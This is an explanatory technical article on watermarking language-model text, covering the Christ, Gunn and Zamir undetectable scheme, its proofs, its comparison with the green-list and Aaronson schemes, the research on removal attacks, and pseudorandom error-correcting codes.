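# Undetectable watermarks for language models: the result of Christ, Gunn and Zamir

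## Marking generated text before May 2023

An undetectable watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's output that nobody can notice without a secret key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) defined this property precisely in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. Under their definition, no efficient program without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even after many queries of its choice. They used standard cryptography to build a watermark that meets this definition.

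A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a next-token distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A sampling program then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This process repeats until the program draws a special token that ends the response. Unless the operator sets the program to always take the most likely token, the same prompt can lead to a huge number of different responses. A watermark for generated text makes use of this range of possible responses by changing how the program draws tokens, without changing the model.

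Entropy, measured in bits, describes how much freedom a model has in choosing its tokens. The Shannon entropy of a distribution is the average of −log₂ p over the tokens it might yield, where p is each token's probability, so an even choice between two tokens has one bit. The empirical entropy of a text the model actually produced is −log₂ of that text's probability, or roughly the number of random bits used to generate it. Three tokens drawn with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1 have an empirical entropy of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 bits. A list of the first 200 prime numbers has almost no entropy, which leaves no room for a watermark. A person and a model would write the same list, so a detector that flagged the model's copy would flag the person's too.

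The remaining ingredients, a secret key and a pseudorandom function, come from cryptography. The key is a random string shared only by the watermarking and detecting programs. The function combines the key with an input, such as the last few tokens of a text, and returns numbers that look random. The same key and input always give the same numbers, so anyone who holds the key can compute them again later. Without the key, an efficient program that can choose inputs and study the outputs has only a negligible advantage in telling the function from a truly random one. A negligible advantage is one that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in the security parameter λ, the number that sets how hard a scheme is to break. The output distribution of any watermark that relies on such a function is therefore computationally indistinguishable from the original, but not identical to it.

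### Detectors that look for a machine-like style

One alternative to a watermark is a classifier trained to distinguish human prose from machine prose. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced one that caught 26% of the AI-written passages in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, a teacher with 80 honest essays and 20 from a chatbot would catch about five of the twenty and accuse about seven honest students. OpenAI had withdrawn the tool by 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy. *AI for scientific integrity*, a survey of such tools, recounts a 2023 comparison in which GPTZero missed 32% of ChatGPT's answers to university test questions and OpenAI's classifier missed 49%. After a paraphrasing program had reworded the answers, they missed 95% and 98%, respectively.

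False accusations also fell more heavily on non-native English writers. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, collected six experiments in which detectors flagged a median of 55.7% of texts by non-native English writers, against 3.2% for native speakers. A plagiarism checker can produce the copied source, but a detector of generated text has no source to produce. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* reported academics' warnings that accused students would have little means of defending themselves.

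On the podcast AXRP (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a reason to expect further decline: a language model's whole purpose is to predict what a human would write, so any fixed classifier should get worse as models get better. That forecast looks less certain now. In August 2026 Aaronson wrote in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that he mainly sends colleagues to Pangram, a newer detector that uses no watermark, as a first line of defence. But even if detectors of this kind are accurate in tests, they have no proven limit on false accusations, as Christ and colleagues stress.

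### The green-list watermark

A watermark replaces the search for a natural difference with a difference that somebody put there on purpose. In January 2023 Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a scheme that favours a changing subset of the vocabulary. In its keyed form, each token comes about as follows:

1. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.
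2. The program applies a pseudorandom function, with the secret key, to the preceding token (or the preceding few) and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The program adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way and draws a token.

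The conversion in the last step exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the bonus multiplies a green token's weight by e^δ. With δ = 2, that factor is about 7.4. (A simpler version of the scheme uses a public hash function in place of the keyed one, which lets anybody run the detector.)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also consider forbidding red tokens outright instead of adding a bonus to green ones. This produces a mark that is detectable within 16 tokens, but it would sometimes stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The bonus has little effect when one token is almost certain. If a red token has a probability of 99%, a δ of 2 still leaves it with at least 93%. Where many tokens are about equally likely, the same bonus strongly favours green ones.

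The detector needs the key and the text, but neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes the green list at each position and counts how many of the T tokens are green. In text written without knowledge of the lists, each token is green with probability γ, so the count should be close to γT, with a variance of Tγ(1−γ). The detector therefore computes

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. Take a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, of which 130 are green. The expected count is 100, the standard deviation is √50 ≈ 7.07, and z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should happen to unmarked text about three times in 100,000.

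Their experiments suggest that the mark is easy to detect in ordinary prose. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, they generated some 500 news-like continuations of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The detector caught 98.4% of the continuations, which averaged 159.5 green tokens each. Most of those it missed had low entropy, typically because the model had nearly copied human text from its training data. The false-positive rate needs some care because it assumes that each token is separate evidence. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human journalist who repeats the name twenty times adds twenty green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

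A more basic problem is that the bonus changes the probabilities. Suppose a green token and a red token each have a 50% chance. With δ = 2, the green token's probability rises to 7.4/(7.4 + 1), or about 88%. Somebody who puts the model in that position 100 times should see the green token about 88 times. The original model would produce it about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The distortion also doesn't cancel out over different keys. If the original split is 70 to 30 and each token is independently equally likely to be green or red, the average over all colourings is about 65 to 35.

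A user of a commercial model would not normally know that the original split was 50 to 50. This is not much of an obstacle, because the green list depends on the preceding tokens, which the user can vary. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete a sentence such as "I bought", followed by a repeated digit, with a random word from a list of four fruits. An unmarked model may well prefer one fruit, but its preference should hardly depend on the digit. Under a green-list watermark, changing the digit changes the green list, so the preference shifts sharply. Gloaguen and colleagues found such watermarks easy to detect in open models that they had marked themselves, but Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, found the same test much harder to interpret on a deployed model whose settings are undisclosed.

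Whether users can notice a watermark may matter because of quality. A detectable change might be harmless, but nobody can promise that it is harmless for every use of the model. Christ and colleagues argue that the developer of a leading model is unlikely to accept that risk. If no efficient program can find any difference between marked and unmarked text, then no efficient test of quality can find one either.

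### Aaronson's scheme

In autumn 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, Aaronson devised a way to mark text without changing the probabilities. He described it that November in a lecture that he later posted online (*My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*), but he never published it as a paper. The fullest statement of the method from that period is in the AXRP interview of April 2023.

For each candidate token i, the program applies a keyed pseudorandom function to the short sequence made up of the last few tokens and the candidate itself. Aaronson used sequences of five, so four preceding tokens plus the candidate. The result is a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that candidate a probability pᵢ, the program picks the token with the largest value of

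rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

An unlikely token has a large exponent, so the program chooses it only if its r is very close to 1. Suppose token A has probability 0.7 and token B has 0.3, and the function returns r = 0.5 for A and r = 0.9 for B. A scores 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37 and B scores 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70, so the program writes B.

If the r's are uniformly random, this rule picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Picking the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(r)/p. For a uniform r, −ln(r) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at an average rate of one per unit of time, and dividing by p changes that rate to p. The rule therefore picks the token whose event comes first among independent random events with rates p₁, p₂ and so on. By a standard result, event i comes first with probability pᵢ divided by the sum of the rates. The rates sum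 to 1, so this probability is pᵢ.

Each choice of token looks like an ordinary draw to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can recompute every token's r and will find that the values are unusually high. Aaronson's detector adds up ln(1/(1−r)) over the text. In unmarked text each token contributes 1 on average. In watermarked text, when there are ten equally likely candidates, the program picks the one with the largest of ten random numbers, and the average contribution is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. With two equally likely candidates it is 1.5. A token that was certain contributes an average of 1, as in unmarked text, so here too the signal comes entirely from entropy. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token, so half the entropy requires four times the text. He reported that a few hundred tokens seemed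 to be enough in a prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner.

The proof holds only if the random numbers are fresh for each draw. A watermark is "distortion-free" if it leaves the distribution of a single response unchanged. Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free, up to the pseudorandomness of the function, for a response in which no context occurs twice. But when the same four tokens occur again, the function returns the same r's. The program then makes the same choice if the model's probabilities are also the same, and usually does if they are similar.

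Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that Aaronson's scheme can make a single response repetitive. They built a version of it for Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, and asked the model for lists, such as one of 20 movies. The model tends to separate list items with the same comma or line break each time. When the scheme used only the previous token as context, that separator determined what came next, and the lists degenerated into repetition. Longer contexts helped a great deal, but even with four tokens the output was sometimes noticeably repetitive. For this reason, Kuditipudi and colleagues do not count the scheme as distortion-free. A still longer context would recur less often, but editing would remove the mark more easily.

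The problem is worse across several responses, where a distortion-free watermark can still be detectable. *Watermarking for Generative Models* (Mantri and Wang, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, likewise calls preserving the distribution a weaker property than undetectability. Christ and colleagues explain in slides on their own work that if the program reuses the same random numbers for every response, the first token, for instance, has the same bias each time. With Aaronson's rule, the key, the prompt and the text so far determine every choice, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get exactly the same response. A model that draws its tokens at random would almost never repeat a long answer. In the earlier case of two tokens at 50% each, repeated trials split 88 to 12 with the green-list watermark and 100 to 0 with Aaronson's rule. Aaronson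 was aware of this and suggested in the AXRP interview mixing in some ordinary random draws, which weakens the watermark in proportion.

Repeated sequences of tokens can reveal the watermark in Aaronson's scheme, but most people do not send the same prompt a hundred times, and long passages of varied prose seldom repeat a sequence by accident. Christ and colleagues describe the scheme in their slides as undetectable for a single token, or for many tokens under a strong assumption about the entropy of the text. A user who chooses the prompts can break that assumption at will, for instance by telling the model to recite a fixed phrase before it answers. In the spring of 2023, it was still unknown whether any watermark could stay hidden from such a user, for every model and every prompt, while remaining easily detectable by whoever holds the key.

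## The 2023 paper: definition, construction and proof

Christ and colleagues answered yes to that question in May 2023, assuming that pseudorandom functions exist. This is a mild assumption in cryptography, equivalent to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. A shorter version of the paper appeared in 2024 at COLT, a conference on learning theory.

### Three requirements

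Christ, Gunn and Zamir define a watermarking scheme as three programs. The first generates a secret key, the second answers prompts with watermarked text, and the third, the detector, takes a text and the key and returns true or false. The detector does not receive the prompt or the model's probabilities.

Christ and colleagues define undetectability through a game. The player is a distinguisher, which can be any program that runs in time polynomial in λ. It can send prompts to the original model and also to a mystery system, which is either the original model again or the watermarked one with a randomly drawn key. The distinguisher may repeat prompts and may choose each one after seeing all earlier answers. At the end it outputs 0 or 1. The scheme is undetectable if, for every such distinguisher D, the difference

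|Pr[D outputs 1 when the mystery system is the original] − Pr[D outputs 1 when it is watermarked]|

is negligible in λ. Only the key is secret, so the distinguisher may know the model and the watermarking program in full.

Soundness limits false alarms. For any fixed text of polynomial length, the detector may return true with only negligible probability over the choice of key. The text must be independent of the key, so the guarantee covers whatever people write on their own, in any language or style, but not a long quotation from a watermarked chatbot.

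Completeness requires the detector to recognise marked text whose empirical entropy is at least some bound b(L), where L is the text's length. The condition has to concern the particular text produced, because a model with high average entropy may still produce mostly text that cannot be marked. For example, a model that gives the same one-word answer 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits has a Shannon entropy of about 100 bits, but 99% of its answers cannot be marked.

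### From tokens to marked bits

The construction works on bits, so the program numbers the tokens in binary and draws each one bit by bit. Seventeen bits are enough for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. The probability that the first bit is 1 is the total probability of all tokens whose number begins with 1. Each later bit follows the same rule among the tokens that are still possible. If tokens 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the first bit is 1 with probability 0.3. When it is 1, the second bit is 1 with probability 0.1/0.3, so token 11 still comes up 10% of the time. The conversion does not change the text's distribution or entropy.

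Let p(1) be the probability that the next bit is 1. An ordinary sampling program could draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and write a 1 if u is at most p(1). The watermarking program does the same but gets u from the keyed pseudorandom function, so the detector can recompute u. The detector adds ln(1/u) to its score if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1−u)) if the bit is 0.

In marked text, a 1 appears only when u is small enough, which tends to make ln(1/u) large. The reverse holds for a 0. In text written without the key, u has no connection with the bit, and each bit adds 1 to the score on average. The average for a marked bit follows from the integral of ln(1/u) between 0 and p, which is p − p ln p. Adding the cases of a 1 and a 0 gives

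(p(1) − p(1) ln p(1)) + (p(0) − p(0) ln p(0)) = 1 + ln 2 × H,

where H is the Shannon entropy of the bit. An even choice adds about 1.69 on average, and a bit that was certain adds 1, as in unmarked text.

### A seed taken from the response itself

So far this resembles a binary version of Aaronson's scheme, and it has the same difficulty of needing fresh numbers u for every response. The program could feed an identifier for each response into the pseudorandom function, but the detector would need to know the identifier. If the identifier were a counter, the operator would have to keep track of every response, and the detector would have to try every value. A random identifier would have to be in the text somewhere, and writing it there directly would make the watermark obvious.

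Christ and colleagues let the opening of each response serve as its identifier:

1. The program draws the first bits with true randomness, exactly as the original model would. It keeps a running total of their empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ, the bits written up to that point become the seed r.
3. From then on, the program feeds the key, the seed and the position of the bit into the pseudorandom function, and uses the result as u.

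The construction also works when a user tells the model to recite a fixed phrase before it answers. The phrase adds almost no entropy, so the program keeps sampling normally until the text that follows brings the total to λ bits. A response that never reaches λ bits stays unmarked.

The detector doesn't have the model's probabilities, so it cannot compute where the seed ended. It tries the first bit as the seed, then the first two bits, and so on through the text. For each candidate, it scores the n remaining bits and flags the text if the score exceeds n + λ√n. In unmarked text, the score of n bits has mean n and standard deviation √n, so the threshold is λ standard deviations above the mean.

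### Why the scheme works

The proof of undetectability starts by replacing the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. If an efficient distinguisher behaved noticeably differently after this change, it would break the pseudorandom function. With a truly random function, the seed comes from ordinary sampling and a new seed gives fresh random numbers for the rest of the response, so the watermarked model differs from the original only if a seed repeats. The program fixes a seed only once its probability has fallen to 2^−λ or less. At the t-th query there are at most t−1 earlier seeds, so the chance of repeating one of them is at most (t−1)·2^−λ. With λ = 128, the total chance of a repeat over a billion queries is below 10⁻²⁰, whatever the prompts.

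For soundness, take a text that is independent of the key. The score of each bit then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Christ and colleagues show that the sum of n such scores exceeds n + λ√n with probability at most (4/5)^λ. The detector tries at most L seeds, so the chance of a false alarm is at most L·(4/5)^λ. For a text of 1,000 tokens, or 17,000 bits, and λ = 128, that is less than one in 100 million. (As with undetectability, the switch back to a pseudorandom function adds a negligible amount.)

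The completeness proof relies on the exponential distribution being memoryless. Given a bit that the program wrote, its score is distributed as ln(1/p) plus an independent exponential variable with mean 1, where p is the probability the bit had. Summed over the marked part, the first term is exactly ln 2 times the empirical entropy of that part. The sum of the exponential variables falls more than λ√n below its mean with probability at most e^(−λ²/2). The text therefore passes the threshold if its entropy is large compared with λ√L, and Christ and colleagues prove that (4/ln 2)·λ√L bits of entropy in the whole response, including the seed, are enough. In ordinary text, entropy grows roughly in proportion to length, while this requirement grows only with the square root of length, so a long enough response will meet it.

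The basic detector needs the response from its first bit. A stronger version of the scheme also works on excerpts, because once a marked block has collected enough entropy, the program uses that block as the seed for the next one. The detector can then find the watermark in any excerpt that contains two complete consecutive blocks, and an excerpt with (8/ln 2)·λ√L bits of entropy is guaranteed to contain them. The detector has to try every possible start and end of the seed block and every possible end of the next block, which is up to L³ combinations. The 2024 version of the pseudocode counts positions from the start of each block, so missing text before the excerpt doesn't affect the count.

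### How much text the detector needs

These proofs describe what happens as λ grows. At a realistic setting, the basic scheme needs a very long text. With λ = 128, 17 bits per token and an assumed entropy of 2 bits per token, the seed uses up 64 tokens. After N further tokens, the average score exceeds that of unmarked text by 2 ln 2 × N, or about 1.39N. The detector requires an excess of 128 × √(17N), or about 528√N. The two are equal at about 145,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the detector would still flag only about half of texts that long. The completeness theorem guarantees detection only from about 2.3 million tokens.

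The detector needs this much text mostly because of its high threshold. A detector that required six standard deviations instead of 128 would need only about 320 marked tokens, plus the 64 for the seed. Trying thousands of candidate seeds would raise the false-alarm rate, but it should stay below one in 10,000 if the detector skips seeds that leave fewer than about 100 bits to score. That rate is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense, but it is comparable to the green-list watermark's.

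The constants in the proof are loose. For λ = 128, the bound (4/5)^λ is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ per candidate, while the inequality from which Christ and colleagues derive it gives less than 10⁻⁵³. For the excerpt version, with its L³ combinations, the simplified bound exceeds 1 for a text of 1,000 tokens and so guarantees nothing, although the true chance of a false alarm is tiny.

Another problem is that λ sets both the length of the seed and the detection threshold in standard deviations. A 128-bit seed is sensible because it makes repeated seeds practically impossible, but a threshold of 128 standard deviations is extreme. Lowering λ to 16 would reduce the text needed in the example to about 2,300 tokens, but then a few hundred answers to the same prompt could contain two with the same seed, and those two would be identical from that point on. A practical version would set the two numbers separately.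 It could also give common tokens shorter codes, as Christ and colleagues suggest, which would reduce the text needed because it is proportional to the number of bits per token.

It is an open problem whether the required entropy must grow with the length of the text. Christ and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits at any length. It generates whole responses until the pseudorandom function maps one of them to a string of b zeros. But each marked response takes about 2^b attempts, and a human text passes the same test with probability 2^−b. With b = 10, the operator would generate about 1,000 responses for each one it delivered and would still wrongly flag about one human text in 1,000.

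### Limits on any undetectable watermark

Some entropy requirement is unavoidable. A response with t bits of empirical entropy has probability 2^−t, so a user who asks often enough can measure how frequently it occurs. A ten-bit response turns up about once in 1,024 answers. If a sound scheme marks a noticeable share of such responses, it must change how often some of them occur. Christ and colleagues prove that a distinguisher can then detect the watermark using a number of queries and a running time that are exponential in t. Short factual answers and recited texts must therefore stay unmarked.

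The other result is that a distinguisher with unlimited computing time can tell a watermarked model from the original. It collects responses from the original model and the mystery system, then runs the detector on all of them with every possible key. If the mystery system is watermarked, the detector with the correct key will flag many of its responses and almost none of the original's. The number of queries is polynomial in the length of the key, but the running time is exponential. With a 128-bit key, a computer testing a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

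A sound watermark that marks a noticeable share of responses therefore cannot leave the distribution over many responses identical. Exact equality is possible only for a limited number of responses, and the key must be long enough to supply a new random number for every bit.

### The three schemes compared

The table below lists the main differences from the two earlier schemes. The lengths in the last row are only roughly comparable because they come from different settings and false-alarm rates.

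| | Green-list watermark | Aaronson's scheme | 2023 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the keyed function | Preceding token or tokens | Last few tokens and the candidate | A passage with at least λ bits of entropy, and the position |
| Distribution of one response | Changed | Preserved if no context repeats | Computationally indistinguishable |
| Many responses to chosen prompts | Visible bias | Repeated answers | Computationally indistinguishable |
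| Detector's work | One pass | One pass | One pass per candidate seed |
| Text needed | 200 tokens in the original experiments | A few hundred tokens in a prototype | About 145,000 tokens in the example above, or 380 with a lower threshold |

### Looking for watermarks from outside

The distinguisher in the definition is a theoretical device, but in 2024 Gloaguen and colleagues built practical ones. Their programs need only a model's answers, not its probabilities or an unmarked copy. The fruit test for green-list watermarks combines ten sentence openings with nine digits and collects 100 answers for each pair. It then shuffles the estimated preferences 10,000 times to measure how often chance alone would produce an equally strong link between them and the digit. The test costs less than $3 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

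Another test detects a watermark from the lack of variety in a model's responses. The scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues reads its random numbers from a fixed list, starting at a random place for each response. With 256 possible starting places, the same prompt can lead to at most 256 different responses. Gloaguen and colleagues asked for 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long. An unmarked model should produce 1,000 different continuations, while the watermarked model should produce about 250. With 2,048 starting places, the expected number rises to about 790, and the test still detected the watermark on all seven open models they tried.

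A third group of schemes switches the watermark off when a context has occurred recently, to avoid repetition. The test for these schemes compares 75 answers given in a repeated context with 75 in a fresh one. All three tests were reliable overall, although the fruit test missed two of eight green-list settings on one model, Qwen2-7B. It also detected SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, on the open model Gemma-7B, once it used the right context length. The tests found no evidence of a watermark on GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. This doesn't prove there was none, since the tests cover only these families of schemes.

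Gloaguen and colleagues considered the 2023 scheme too slow to be practical and did not run their tests on it, but they borrowed its central idea for a variant of Aaronson's scheme that marks a token only if the preceding few tokens had enough entropy. As they raised the required entropy, their test lost power faster than the key holder's detector did. The variant has no proof of undetectability, but the result suggests that measuring entropy helps against real tests as well as theoretical ones.

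Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, implemented the basic version of the 2023 scheme, with λ = 16 in their published examples. GPT-4 Turbo rated the quality of 250 completions from each system they compared, and its ratings showed no significant difference between marked and unmarked text. This is weak evidence for undetectability, since the ratings varied widely and GPT-4 Turbo was not looking for a watermark. The proof is stronger evidence. The more informative speed measurements showed that generation was slower than normal, almost entirely because of the conversion to bits, and that detection took between 10 and 10,000 seconds per text. The code was not optimised, but the computation needed for detection also grows with the square of the text's length.

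In *Mark My Words*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) tested only part of the scheme. They kept the rule for choosing bits but replaced the seed with a fixed number of preceding tokens, partly to avoid trying every seed length, so the proof of undetectability does not apply to their version. In their comparison on Llama 2, the green-list watermark needed the least text for detection at the usual settings, a median of about 60 tokens at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and did not measurably reduce the quality of prose. They concluded that undetectability is not crucial for ordinary writing. Fairoze and colleagues objected that a small model had judged the quality and that a better judge might detect a difference.

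Programming is a harder case for the green-list watermark, because a single wrong token can break a program. Piet and colleagues found that the watermark, with settings chosen for prose, reduced Llama-3-8B's pass rate on programming tests from 17.5% to 11%. Aaronson's rule, with a short context, reduced it to 11.5%. Only schemes that took their random numbers from a sufficiently long fixed list matched the unmarked model, and the most efficient of these left a detectable mark in just 28% of the programs.

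## Removing the watermark, and codes that survive edits, 2023 to 2026

The excerpt version of Christ and colleagues' scheme guarantees detection as long as one unbroken stretch of the response with enough entropy survives. A student therefore can't evade detection by writing a new introduction and conclusion around a long copied passage.

Changes inside the passage do more damage. Every bit of a seed must be correct for the detector to use it, because the pseudorandom function returns unrelated numbers if even one bit differs. In the earlier example with 2 bits of entropy per token, the basic scheme's seed takes up the first 64 tokens. If an editor replaces 5% of tokens at random, the whole seed survives with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%. If the editor replaces 10%, the probability falls to about one in 850. Replacing a token after the seed affects only that token's share of the score,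 but adding or deleting one shifts all later bits out of position.

Christ and colleagues acknowledge that rewording, translation and small edits scattered through the text can all remove the mark. The green-list watermark and Aaronson's scheme have a similar weakness, since they also depend on runs of consecutive tokens. Some of these changes make the text worse, but a proof of robustness cannot rely on that.

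A shorter seed would survive edits more often but repeat sooner. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes this trade-off for all schemes that feed earlier text into a keyed function. If the function reads ℓ bits, the mark tolerates only an error rate well below 1/ℓ, and repeated inputs appear after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) samples. With ℓ = 10, a few dozen samples would be enough to reveal the mark.

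### Text assembled from single tokens

Undetectability limits how robust a watermark can be. If a user can choose the beginning of a response and have the model continue from there, the user can build a text by taking each new token from a separate response. Christ and colleagues prove that such a text carries no mark, whatever undetectable scheme the operator uses.

The first token of a response must have almost exactly the same probabilities as in the original model. Otherwise a distinguisher could repeat the query many times, count how often each token comes first and notice the difference. The deviation at each step is negligible, and so is the sum of the deviations over a text of polynomial length. A text assembled from these first tokens therefore has practically the same distribution as text from the unmarked model. Since the unmarked model doesn't depend on the key, soundness implies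 that the detector will almost never flag the assembled text. In the 2023 scheme, this text is unmarked because every response begins with truly random draws and each query ends long before the marking starts.

The theorem depends on the user's ability to fix the start of a response. In 2023, OpenAI's developer interface, Playground, allowed this, but ChatGPT did not. A user can ask any model to begin with certain words, but the model may not comply, and the request may change the probabilities of what follows. Christ and colleagues reply that a watermark meant to work for every model must also work for models that do comply.

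Cost was the other obstacle. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, a response of 8,000 tokens cost $0.48 normally and $960.36 one token at a time, because each query had to include all the text so far. Christ and colleagues concluded that the method was probably impractical for texts of reasonable length. However, cost was a much smaller obstacle for short texts, because it grows with the square of the length. At the same prices, an essay of 1,000 tokens would have cost about $15 instead of 6 cents.

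The theorem doesn't rule out watermarks that survive a limited class of changes. Christ and colleagues left open how wide that class could be, and whether a detector could work from scattered pieces of a response instead of one unbroken stretch.

### Watermarks in the Sand

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible, whether or not they are undetectable. They call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. Their argument relies partly on the fact that the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. For example, a student who wants to cheat only needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it says something different.

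The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a response is as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that can lead, step by step, from any good response to any other. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, and repeats. After enough steps of this random walk, the distribution of the text no longer depends on the starting response. The text is then independent of the key, and the detector will flag it no more often than it flags human writing.

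The number of changes needed is proportional to the walk's mixing time, which is the number of steps until its starting point has almost no effect on where it is. If half of all changes preserve quality and the detector wrongly flags 10% of unmarked texts, the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about 45%. The basic version of the theorem assumes only that the walk works from responses of at least median quality. Extending the assumption to nearly all responses raises the rate to nearly 90%. The assumption fails for a prompt with only one good answer, but no scheme can mark that answer.

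Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on news-like texts of 200 tokens from Llama-2-7B. A much weaker model replaced a few words at a time, and a program trained on human preferences judged the results. Zhang and colleagues tested three schemes with publicly available code, including the green-list watermark and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, but not the 2023 scheme. The average z-score of the green-list texts fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual threshold of 4. GPT-4 preferred the originals only slightly, by an average of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the weaker model wrote whole texts, GPT-4 rated all 40 of them much worse than Llama's, so the attack did not need a model that could write as well as Llama.

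Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, the main reply. They took two responses to the same prompt, ran the random walk from one of them and asked language models which one the final text came from. After as many as 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document, the models identified the correct origin in all 4,555 tests, although a few cases required a stronger model, so the final text still contained traces of its starting point. Automatic judges of quality were also unreliable. The best one reached an F1 score of 77% against human judgements, a measure that combines precision and recall.

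The walk may also be unable to reach some good texts. Turning one good story into a completely different one by small changes might produce incoherent mixtures of the two along the way, which the attacker's quality test would reject.

In these experiments the attack removed the mark in 26% of cases on average, or about 10% after human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse. These averages include weak methods, such as changing single words, that a sensible attacker would avoid. Rewording one sentence at a time removed the green-list watermark in 57% of cases, or 20% after the human review. Against SIR, a related scheme that uses the meaning of the preceding text, the same method succeeded in 49% of cases after review. The review used ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination of scheme and method, so the individual figures are rough.

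The tracing test is also a stricter standard than removal, because a text can keep the subject and outline of its original long after it has lost the watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore have good evidence against a condition of the proof, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe in practice. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues expected better models to help attackers more than defenders. Neither side disputes that weak watermarks are possible, and Zhang and colleagues consider them useful, for example, for keeping generated text out of training data.

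### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn aimed to build an undetectable watermark that provably survives a specified class of edits. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. This redundancy normally creates a visible pattern, which an undetectable watermark cannot have. A pseudorandom code avoids this problem because its codewords look random to any efficient program without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after errors.

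The watermarking program generates a fresh codeword for each response and uses one bit of it, x, to steer each bit of text. Let p be the model's probability that the next bit is 1:

- If p is at most 1/2, the program writes a 1 with probability 2p when x is 1, and always writes a 0 when x is 0.
- If p is above 1/2, the program always writes a 1 when x is 1, and writes a 0 with probability 2(1−p) when x is 0.

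Since x looks like a fair coin toss, the overall probability of a 1 is still p. For p = 0.3, the program writes a 1 60% of the time when x is 1 and never when x is 0, which makes 30% overall. The text then agrees with the codeword 80% of the time. This agreement rises to 100% when p is 0.5 and falls to 50% when p is 0 or 1. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and later substitutions just add more noise.

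To find the codeword, the detector uses a secret list of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions, and in an error-free codeword the number of 1s in those positions is even. (The full construction also masks each codeword with a random string, which the detector takes into account.) In unmarked text, each check holds half the time. In marked text, one error breaks a check, but two errors in the same check cancel out. If a check covers three positions and errors flip 10% of the bits at random, the check holds with probability

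0.9³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.729 + 0.027 = 0.756.

With 1,000 such checks, about 756 should hold in marked text and 500 in unmarked text, where the standard deviation is about 16. Even if errors flip 30% of the bits, about 53% of the checks still hold, which is enough to detect the watermark with 10,000 checks. The checks use positions from all over the codeword, so no particular stretch has to stay intact.

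Somebody without the key can find short checks by trying every small set of positions. Longer checks are harder to find, but errors break them more often. At the same 10% error rate, a check on 14 positions holds only 52% of the time. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length. The number of possible checks then grows faster than any polynomial, and the detector can still tolerate a constant rate of errors.

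The encoder also flips some bits of each codeword, because otherwise ordinary linear algebra could reveal the pattern from enough codewords. The code's security then depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). The task is to distinguish truly random bits from bits that are each the parity of a known selection of secret random bits, with occasional errors. A second problem, planted XOR, is to tell whether a random-looking linear code contains a hidden sparse check. Christ and Gunn assume either that both problems are hard for polynomial-time programs, or that LPN alone is hard even for programs whose running time is exponential in the square root of the problem's size. Either assumption is stronger than the one behind the 2023 scheme, which needed only that pseudorandom functions exist.

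### Insertions and deletions

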